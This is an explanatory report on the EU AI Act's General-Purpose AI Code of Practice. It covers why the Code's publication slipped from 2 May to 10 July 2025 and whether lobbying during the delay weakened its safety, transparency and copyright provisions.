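# The delay of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from May to July 2025

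## The Code of Practice and its 2 May 2025 deadline

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they meet the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before those rules began to apply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025, which left 23 days before the rules applied. Critics said the extra weeks had let companies weaken the text, while industry said too little time remained and asked the EU to pause the law.

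### The duties behind the Code

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained on a large amount of data and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no rules for these models. Lawmakers added the rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

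The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of that part of the Act, sets four duties for providers. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models with public weights (the numbers that training produces) are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

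A GPAI model with systemic risk is, roughly, one of the most capable models of its time. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission's March 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and the number of companies developing such models at "a handful". Under *Article 55*, reproduced on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, these companies have additional duties. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

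The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms. Article 55 requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" but names no protocol. Article 53 requires providers to respect the wishes of rights-holders who have reserved their works from text and data mining, but does not settle which technical signals count as a reservation. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research note for members of the European Parliament, uses the copyright duty as its example of why the law needed a second document. Rights-holders wanted strict technical measures, providers wanted more freedom, and legal uncertainty made both positions arguable. The final Code commits signatories to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not collect, and to honouring other suitable machine-readable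 signals.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They were still some years away in 2025, so the Act made the Code a stopgap on which providers may rely "until a harmonised standard is published". A code is also easier to revise than a statute, which matters when evaluation methods change from one year to the next.

### Who drafted it

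The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, organised the drafting of the Code. It appointed thirteen independent experts in computer science, AI governance and law as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text using comments from companies, academics, rights-holders and civil society groups.

Drafting began with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page describing the process as of March 2025. The participants split into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, and could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Providers, as the Code's main addressees, also had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, followed the work. Three public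 drafts came out, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. By the end, the European Commission counted over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The final Code has three chapters (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. Marcelin and Apraxine counted 40 measures across the three chapters, five of them on copyright.

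The AI Office wrote the template for the public summary of training content on its own, outside the Code, and every provider has to use it, including those that did not sign the Code. The Code's drafters had no mandate to define a GPAI model, change the systemic-risk threshold or settle questions about fines.

### What "voluntary" means

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider must comply with Article 53, and also with Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk. A signatory can show compliance by pointing to its adherence to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must, in the words of both articles, "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

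The European Commission said in its guidance on signing that, for signatories, enforcement would focus on whether they kept to the Code. Other providers would have to report their measures and explain how these satisfied the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. They might also face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office would know less about what they were doing. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, so its delay inconvenienced them too.

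Only a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it complies. Signing the Code does not, although the Commission may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A company may also sign only some chapters, but it must then prove compliance by other means for the rest.

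Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It also allows the European Commission to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law. It was not obvious which step providers had to wait for before relying on the Code. In March 2025 the Commission described the Code as a means of showing compliance once an implementing act had approved it, but by July its guidance on signing treated a positive assessment as enough. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that assessment on 1 August 2025. Companies therefore had a final text on 10 July but could formally rely on it only from 1 August, the day before their duties began.

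### What the law required by May

Article 56(9) sets the deadline. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces the wording that applied in 2025: codes of practice "shall be ready at the latest by 2 May 2025". "Shall" makes this an obligation, but the sentence does not specify who must fulfil it. The next sentence directs the AI Office to "take the necessary steps", including inviting providers to sign. Neither sentence requires companies to produce a code.

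According to the European Commission's *Recital 179*, the Code should be ready by 2 May "in view of enabling providers to demonstrate compliance on time". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They are not binding by themselves, but courts and officials use them to work out what lawmakers intended. The Commission gave the same reason for the date in its March 2025 questions and answers, saying that providers needed sufficient time before the rules applied in August, three months later.

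Even if the drafters had finished on 2 May, the Code would not have been fully endorsed at the start of the three months that followed. The Commission's March 2025 timetable put the assessment by the AI Office and the AI Board after publication of the final text, so the assessment would have taken up some of that period.

The second half of Article 56(9) sets a later date, 2 August 2025. If a code could not be finalised by then, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission "may provide" common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55, but it did not have to. It would have needed to adopt the rules through implementing acts, and a committee of member-state experts can reject a draft of these by qualified majority. Unlike the Code, the rules would have been legally binding. Neither condition was met, because the Code was published by 10 July and passed its assessment on 1 August.

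The Act attaches no consequence to missing the May date alone, neither a penalty nor a route to common rules. The delay also did not postpone providers' duties, which were to begin on 2 August 2025 with or without the Code, because Article 113, on application dates, makes no exception for a late code. Lawmakers had even allowed for there being no code at all. Recital 117, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, lets providers show compliance by other adequate means if codes or standards "are not available". Companies did lose time to prepare against a known text, and the Act gave them no compensation for it.

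The EU has since amended parts of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, which sets the old and new wording side by side, shows that the amendments changed who assesses codes but left paragraph 9 as it was.

### The calendar

Legal duties for new GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (the application date). The Commission could start investigating and fining providers a year later, on 2 August 2026 (the enforcement date).

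The gap comes from the structure of Article 113. In its original wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* preserves, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but a list of chapters applies earlier. The list includes the chapter on GPAI models, which applies from August 2025, but expressly excludes Article 101, on fines for GPAI providers. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures are in Chapter IX, which is not on the list, so they apply from August 2026.

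For a year, providers had binding duties, but the Commission could not punish a breach. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes that year as one of "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and the companies. If signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would still treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and could order it to withdraw a model from the market.

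The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirms that providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027.

| Date | Event | Days from 2 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Code due | 92 before |
| 10 July 2025 | Code published | 23 before |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to new models | 0 |
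| 2 August 2026 | Commission can investigate and fine | 365 after |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market must comply | 730 after |

The Act's schedule left 92 days between the finished Code and the application date. The 69-day delay cut that period by exactly three quarters, to 23 days. The proportional reduction was smaller for later deadlines. Companies had 388 days between the final text and the first possible fine instead of 457, about 15% fewer. For models already on the market, the time between the final text and the compliance date fell from 822 days to 753, or about 8%.

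On 18 July 2025, after the Code had come out, the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. A company unsure whether it counted as a provider, for example because it had modified somebody else's model, had 15 days between the guidelines and the application date.

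## Why the deadline was missed

The drafting was already behind schedule in February 2025, more than two months before the deadline. The Commission later blamed requests for longer consultation. Journalists and lobbyists gave other reasons, including pressure from the US government, arguments over what the Code could cover, and a staff shortage.

### From the third draft to the final text

The third draft was due in the week of 17 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but came out on 11 March, about three weeks late. The European Commission gave participants until 30 March to comment in writing and still promised the final Code for May (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). That left the drafters 33 days between the last comments and the legal deadline.

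In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft. By the end of the month the Commission was giving two different dates for the Code. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the Commission had mentioned May or June in a consultation on its separate guidelines for GPAI models, while the AI Office was telling participants by email to expect the Code "ahead of August 2025".

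On the day of the deadline, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other providers now knew the deadline would be missed and might have to wait a couple more months. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said on 12 May that the Code would come "before the summer", which meant July, according to Newman (2025) in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*.

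By 10 June the Commission was aiming to publish the code in the first week of July. *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was holding talks with individual companies that week, and that the companies had still not seen the parts on copyright. On 3 July officials presented the main changes at an online closing plenary, according to an open letter written by a group of participants the next day (European Writers' Council, *Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission published the text on 10 July, 102 days after written comments had closed.

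### The Commission's explanation

An AI Office official told Kroet (*US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*) that the Commission had missed the date because it "received a number of requests" to extend the consultations. In a notice quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Office told participants that it had also delayed the Code to allow four weeks for responses to the consultation on the guidelines.

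The timeline suggests that the unfinished guidelines, which companies needed to know whether the Code concerned them, contributed to the delay. In March the Commission had promised the guidelines only "in due time", and its four-week consultation on them had just opened at the end of April, so it could not finish by 2 May. Bertuzzi also named work to align the Code with the guidelines as one of two causes of the delay.

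Aligning the Code with the guidelines cannot explain the whole delay, however. The Commission published the Code eight days before the guidelines, so it did not need to publish the finished guidelines first. It had also chosen when to start consulting on them.

The requests for more time are harder to verify. The AI Office said that "all stakeholders" had asked for longer feedback cycles, but no public document shows who made the requests or when. People on every side disliked the third draft. STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an update from an association of academic publishers, reports that rights-holders feared the draft would undermine their existing legal protections and that Spain and other governments wanted a comprehensive revision. These objections to the text don't show that anyone asked for a longer consultation.

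No fourth public draft appeared during the extra weeks. When STM wrote its update, the AI Office had postponed the Code but had not announced another chance to submit formal comments. This makes it less likely that the delay was meant to gather more feedback from everyone.

### What the US government asked for

The US letter became public on 25 April, a week before the deadline. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the Mission had sent the letter to several European governments as well as the Commission, and that the Mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed receiving the letter, but the Commission did not release it, so accounts of what the Mission wanted come from journalists and their sources.

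*How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gives the most detailed list of US demands, drawing on a commentary that sets out the US position. The US government wanted a more flexible and less prescriptive Code that kept closer to the AI Act. It also asked for stronger protection of trade secrets and a clearer account of how the Code related to EU copyright law. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025), in Politico, quotes the US Mission to the EU's complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". US technology companies had been making the same complaint for months.

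The Mission's request went beyond the Code. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the letter, that the Mission asked the EU to pause the phased introduction of the entire AI Act unless the EU addressed US concerns. Bertuzzi described a similar choice between pausing the Act and at least fixing the Code. Headlines about "ditching" the rulebook therefore somewhat overstated the demand. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, reported that the US government also offered the help of its own technical experts.

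The letter could have lengthened the delay but cannot have started it, because the third draft was late well before the Mission wrote. In early May the AI Office official told Kroet that US companies were "very proactive" and that their attitude did not seem to have changed with the new administration. The official was denying that companies were withdrawing from the process, but the remarks don't establish whether the Commission took longer in order to satisfy them or their government.

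At least one company had openly looked to Washington for help. In February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. He added that the US administration was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure the administration understood what these companies were experiencing, as Volpicelli and colleagues recount.

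### Why the Commission wanted signatures

The Commission did not legally need the largest companies to sign, since the Act bound them anyway. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) pointed out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission could also formally approve the Code even if they refused to sign, which would make it the official way of assessing compliance.

A refusal would have been politically awkward. Since adopting the Act, the EU had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness. Marcelin and Apraxine trace this shift to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on closing Europe's innovation gap, and to the Commission's April 2025 action plan for AI, which promised to cut red tape. The Commission had to turn the Act's general duties into detailed measures while promising businesses simpler rules.

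In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (2025), MLex reporter Luca Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Commission was under pressure to show that the Act did not hold back innovation. AI companies choosing to sign the code would be the best proof. The Commission probably had a practical motive too. The AI Office had few staff and would have to assess each non-signatory's own method of compliance.

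The Commission tried to make signing the code attractive. Regnier said signatories would get more trust from the AI Office and a lighter administrative burden. According to Bertuzzi, officials also proposed a grace period to providers in private meetings, and the Commission acknowledged this only after press reports. He thought companies that refused to sign were inviting scrutiny, since the Commission could start sending them questions well before it had the power to fine them.

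This gave the companies bargaining power. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", and that a provider could therefore demand a weaker text by threatening not to sign. Both wanted a strict Code. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, an advocacy group that campaigned on the drafts. But Haeck, who was outside the dispute, described the same problem, writing that the Commission had to publish something that met its own aims and was still acceptable to large technology companies and the Trump administration.

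As a concession, the Commission eventually let companies sign only parts of the Code. In early May, the AI Office official said that this option was not yet on the table. Bertuzzi called it the Commission's last resort, because every major provider might opt out of the same part, which would leave that part with no significance.

On 2 May, Bertuzzi reported that the other cause of the delay was the effort to win signatures, and Newman repeated this ten days later. Both wrote for MLex and gave the reasons in nearly the same words, so the second report adds little independent support. The June talks with companies are better evidence, at least of how the Commission used the extra time, but they do not prove that it let the deadline pass in order to hold them.

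### Arguments over scope

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for large technology companies, blamed the drafters. Boniface de Champris, a policy manager there, told Haeck that months had been spent on "debates that went beyond the AI Act's agreed scope", including a proposal that EU legislators had explicitly rejected. He did not name the proposal in the published quotation.

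CCIA had made this argument before the deadline, warning that off-topic discussions could delay the process. Its examples were copyright law and companies' internal risk management. Those are poor examples, because Articles 53 and 55 impose duties in both areas and the Code had to cover them.

A narrower version of the complaint is more plausible, namely that some measures in the draft went further than the Act requires, even on subjects the Act covers. A Google executive made this objection to the provisions on copyright and third-party testing of models. Arguing about such measures must have taken time, but the companies were one side of the argument, so the time it took is not evidence that the drafters alone were at fault.

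### Staff and timetable

Bertuzzi himself argued in the interview with Jahangir that the Act set "unrealistic deadlines". He said members of the European Parliament had pushed for a tight schedule during the negotiations, while the Commission was used to the slower pace of competition cases. The Commission had also delivered other guidelines late, and by mid-July almost no member state had appointed the national authorities that the Act required by 2 August.

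The European Commission counted nine months between the AI Act's entry into force and the May deadline, but drafting did not begin until two of those months had passed. The drafters then took 35 days to get from the first draft to the second and 82 days to get from the second to the third. That left them 52 days before the deadline to write the final version and settle any issues still open from the earlier drafts.

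The AI Office was also understaffed. About half a year before the GPAI rules applied, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, put its staff at around 85, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200. By mid-May 2025 the office had 100 full-time positions and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). The office had advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had not filled the post.

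Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes slow recruitment to months of bureaucracy, a requirement of EU citizenship, and advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, far below what leading AI companies pay. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the post of head of AI safety was vacant from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025.

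It is unclear how much the vacancies slowed the Code. Outside experts wrote it, so drafting could continue despite unfilled posts in the AI Office. But the office organised the consultations and prepared the guidelines at the same time, and a larger staff might have started the guidelines sooner. None of these accounts identifies a drafting step that was delayed because a particular post was unfilled.

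### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. A tight schedule and a small staff would make it harder to fit in another round of consultation, and talks to win over a company also collect its feedback. The sources disagree mainly about who was to blame. The AI Office was defending its own record when it cited requests from all sides, and CCIA spoke for companies that wanted a narrower Code. Voss was arguing for a bigger AI Office, while MLex had no comparable stake in the text.

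The third draft was three weeks late, which alone would have delayed the Code until the second half of May. The four-week consultation on the guidelines would have ended at about the same time. Neither explains the further delay through June and early July, when the Commission was talking to companies individually. The search for signatories is therefore a plausible reason for the last few weeks of delay, although the experts also needed time to revise the text after the consultations. No public document shows when the Commission decided to let the deadline pass, or how much the US letter influenced that decision.

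## Did the delay allow the Code to be weakened?

Critics said the extra weeks let large AI companies weaken the Code. That charge depends on four premises: the final Code requires less of providers than the third draft did, the drafters made those changes after 2 May, providers' privileged access caused them, and a Code finished on time would not have contained them. The final Code requires less on several points but more on others. The published texts do not show when or why the drafters made each change.

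### Dilution before the deadline

The best-documented changes that weakened the Code, by asking less of providers or letting the public see less, came before the delay. On 30 April 2025, two days before the deadline, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting process. It draws on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers, including ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, but anyone can check many of their claims about the text against the drafts.

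They found that Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make assessing large-scale, illegal discrimination optional. The second draft, of December 2024, had required providers to assess it as a systemic risk. The third draft made it optional unless providers could reasonably foresee the discrimination and it was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, but does not prove that they caused the change. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they made the change because they wanted to limit the mandatory list to risks specific to the most capable models, and thought that other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt better with the rest.

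The copyright measures also became softer. The second draft had proposed "copyright due diligence" on datasets that a provider obtained from others, and Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that a ban on infringing uses of a model was replaced by a requirement for reasonable efforts against infringing output. This is weaker evidence of softening, because the third draft still required providers to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, except for open-source models.

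The chairs' notes on the third draft list other requirements that were weakened or dropped. The second draft had required companies to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage systemic risk, and their model reports, which cover each model's risks and the reasons for releasing it. The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The chairs also dropped a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models and a separate assessment of whether companies were following their own frameworks. They explained that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had complained about paperwork. This is the clearest acknowledgement that company feedback changed the text, although the consultation existed to gather such feedback.

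In March, politicians who had negotiated the Act protested against the loophole for fundamental-rights risks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" about it to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology.

### The third draft and the final Code compared

The table compares the third draft with the final Code. Its entries on the final safety rules come from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its entries on the final copyright and transparency rules come from the law firm Freshfields' comparison, *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

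| Subject | Third draft, 11 March | Final Code, 10 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | At least RAND SL3 | A goal that each company defines, within limits | Looser |
| Publication of safety documents | Frameworks, and model reports or summaries, where necessary | Summaries where necessary, with an exemption for "similarly safe" models | Looser |
| Protection of whistleblowers | A separate commitment | One example of a healthy risk culture | Looser |
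| Reporting to the AI Office during development | An assessment specific to the model | No equivalent | Looser |
| Model report to the AI Office | Due by release | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report | Looser |
| Training data crawled by others | Reasonable efforts to check how it was collected | No equivalent | Looser |
| General model documentation | Kept until 10 years after withdrawal | Kept until 10 years after release | Looser |
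| External evaluation before release | From November 2025, with exceptions | No starting date, wider exceptions | Mixed |
| Fundamental-rights risks | For potential consideration | Companies must examine them but decide which are systemic | Somewhat firmer |
| Updates to model reports | After material changes | Also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Firmer |
| Crawling of piracy websites | Reasonable efforts to avoid them | Companies must avoid them | Firmer |
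| Reproduction of copyrighted training content | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards | Firmer |
| Records of serious incidents | 3 years | 5 years | Firmer |
| Safety documentation | Kept until 12 months after retirement | Kept until 10 years after release | Usually firmer |

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 to 10, but this is weak evidence that the Code was diluted. Freshfields attributes the fall to consolidating commitments and moving technical content to annexes. The rows of the table also differ in importance, so counting them would not show whether the Code as a whole became weaker.

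The final Code no longer requires SL3, a security level defined by RAND, a US research organisation, for protecting model weights against well-resourced attackers other than states. Companies set their own security goal, but it must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these external threats as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one attack. SL3 addresses much the same kind of attacker, so companies have less freedom than the phrase "self-defined goal" suggests.

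The list of protective measures became stricter in one respect. The third draft listed encryption of weights, background checks and similar measures as examples, while the final Code requires companies to adopt the listed measures or find alternatives that achieve the same objectives. But the drafters also removed a duty to strengthen protection when a company foresees more capable attackers, and they exempted any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

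The final Code requires companies to publish less than the March draft did, but the larger cut came before the May deadline. In July, MEPs questioned the Commission about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency, which overstates the change between the two texts. Companies must still publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, a condition that was already in the March draft. However, a company may now summarise its framework instead of publishing the redacted document, and the summary of a model report no longer has to include the reasons for releasing the model. Models that count as similarly safe to an earlier one need no published report.

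**Whistleblowers.** The third draft committed companies not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The final text describes retaliation in more detail and extends the protection to people who publish information, but it lists this protection only as one possible indicator of a healthy risk culture. A company could therefore argue that it promotes such a culture in other ways. EU whistleblower law still applies, but the chairs had added the separate commitment partly because stakeholders worried that this law did not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees.

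Companies must still have independent outsiders evaluate systemic-risk models before release. The drafters moved this duty from its own commitment to an appendix, but a binding measure refers to that appendix. They also removed the grace period that would have lasted until November 2025. As in the third draft, a company may go ahead without outsiders if it searches properly, finds nobody qualified and takes the added uncertainty into account.

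The other exception, for similarly safe models, became wider. Under the third draft, a model with any additional capability did not qualify, but the final Code allows minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

The missed deadline slightly widened the set of models that companies could use as references for safety. The third draft let them use models released before 2 May 2025, even if those models had not gone through the Code's risk process. Samwald and colleagues moved the cut-off to the chapter's publication, so models released during the 69-day delay could also serve as references if companies had no reason to think those models' risks were unacceptable.

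Companies must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access after a model's release, and this access now includes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before an answer) where available. But a company can normally delay publication of the researchers' findings for 30 business days, about six weeks, up from 30 days in the third draft.

**Fundamental rights.** The mandatory list still contains only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters did not put large-scale discrimination back on it, but they did make the search for other risks more structured. Companies must now list possible risks based on five categories, including fundamental rights, and must draw on examples such as discrimination and privacy. They then analyse these risks and decide which are systemic.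 This partly answers the complaint about optional risks, although companies still make the decision that worried the MEPs in March.

Freshfields concludes that the final copyright chapter "significantly raises the bar for compliance", because firm commitments replaced "best efforts" language. Companies must also respond to complaints from rights-holders within a reasonable time. The firm's conclusion is a little too strong, because companies can still argue about which safeguards against copied output are "appropriate and proportionate", and the firm's list of the five final measures includes nothing like the third draft's measure on data that others had crawled. That measure was what remained of the due diligence requirements that Google and Microsoft had opposed. Its removal is probably the best example of the final round weakening the Code in a way that companies were known to want.

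With one exception, the final Code makes providers keep records for longer, which favours regulators. The third draft would have required providers to keep earlier versions of their general model documentation for ten years after withdrawing a model. In the final Code, the ten years start when the model enters the market. For a model on sale for three years, this cuts the total period from 13 years to 10.

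### When the drafters made the changes

No public version appeared in the 121 days between the third draft and the final Code, so a change first seen in July could have been made in April, before the deadline, or in June, after it.

The drafters had always planned to revise the text. The European Commission announced in March that the third draft began the last drafting round and that the experts would use the feedback to finalise the Code. The chairs wrote that the draft still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. They also planned more workshops with providers and warned that they would need more time for consultation.

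Some of the later dilutions continued work that the chairs had described in March. The chairs had already said that the assessments companies would send to the AI Office needed further streamlining, and the drafters then removed the model-specific assessment. The chairs had also introduced the SL3 security goal in response to complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive about security measures. Letting companies define their own goal gave them still more flexibility, although the drafters restored the list of measures at the same time.

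Other changes reversed the March text. The chairs had denied that model reports needed an update every six months, but the final Code introduced this requirement for the most capable models. This addition would be hard to explain if the final round had served only to satisfy providers.

### Who had access to the drafters

Providers had better access than other participants from the start. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but that only providers could attend the dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. The other 350 or so organisations took part in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. The AI Office usually considered the ten most popular questions, and participants could not unmute themselves to reply.

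Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible. According to the investigation's sources, the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not.

The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The council's representatives were among those interviewed for the investigation, so this is not independent confirmation.

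Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and told Kroet that everyone involved had "the same opportunity" to contribute, through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which the chairs listed among the main features of the process.

A better defence is that providers needed separate meetings because they would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones were practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the AI Office gave providers direct access and also included civil society, which the Act did not require. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

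Regnier's reply also came before the most serious allegation about the delay. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few leading US companies had been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They did not name the companies or cite documents. The MLex report of individual talks in June supports the claim about meetings, but any early access at that point did not include the copyright parts.

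Another complaint was about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The French firm Wavestone led the consortium, together with the consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to providers. Microsoft had given Wavestone a partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several US providers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

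*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups planned to take this on 4 June to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The groups said the Commission had not responded to them, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups had consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. The consultants' role began long before May, so even a proven conflict would not show that the delay weakened the Code.

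A day after the Code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign it and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* (2025). Meta later refused to sign. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thought both sides had won something. The companies' hesitation suggests that they did not control the outcome, but it is weak evidence against dilution, since a company can win concessions and still want more.

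### Would a Code finished in May have been stricter?

Companies could obtain concessions without a delay. The Code had already become weaker between the second and third drafts, before the deadline, when providers already had their own workshops. Providers would have had another round of workshops and written comments even if the Commission had published the Code on 2 May. Several of the later changes also follow from complaints that the chairs had accepted by March.

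The delay did give companies more opportunities to seek concessions. The Commission wanted their signatures, and in June it was talking to them individually while most participants had no new text to comment on. A company could plausibly have won a concession then that it had failed to get in April. The missing measure on third-party data and the narrower publication duty may be examples, but no public evidence links either change to a meeting in May or June.

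The extra weeks may equally have produced some of the firmer provisions. Rights-holders and civil society groups had attacked the third draft, and the final Code moved closer to their positions on piracy websites, complaints and the examination of fundamental-rights risks. A version of the text from around 2 May would show which changes came later, and records of the June meetings would help show who asked for them.

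## Were companies left too little time?

Companies argued that they could not prepare to follow a Code they had not seen. It appeared 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply, so they wanted the duties postponed. They had a good case for a few months of tolerance, and a much weaker one for a two-year pause. The Commission largely granted the few months to companies that signed the Code.

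### Who asked for a delay

Some governments also wanted a delay and discussed "stopping the clock", which means passing a new law to postpone dates in an existing one. The EU had already done this for rules on companies' sustainability duties, and Poland suggested doing the same for the AI Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI*.

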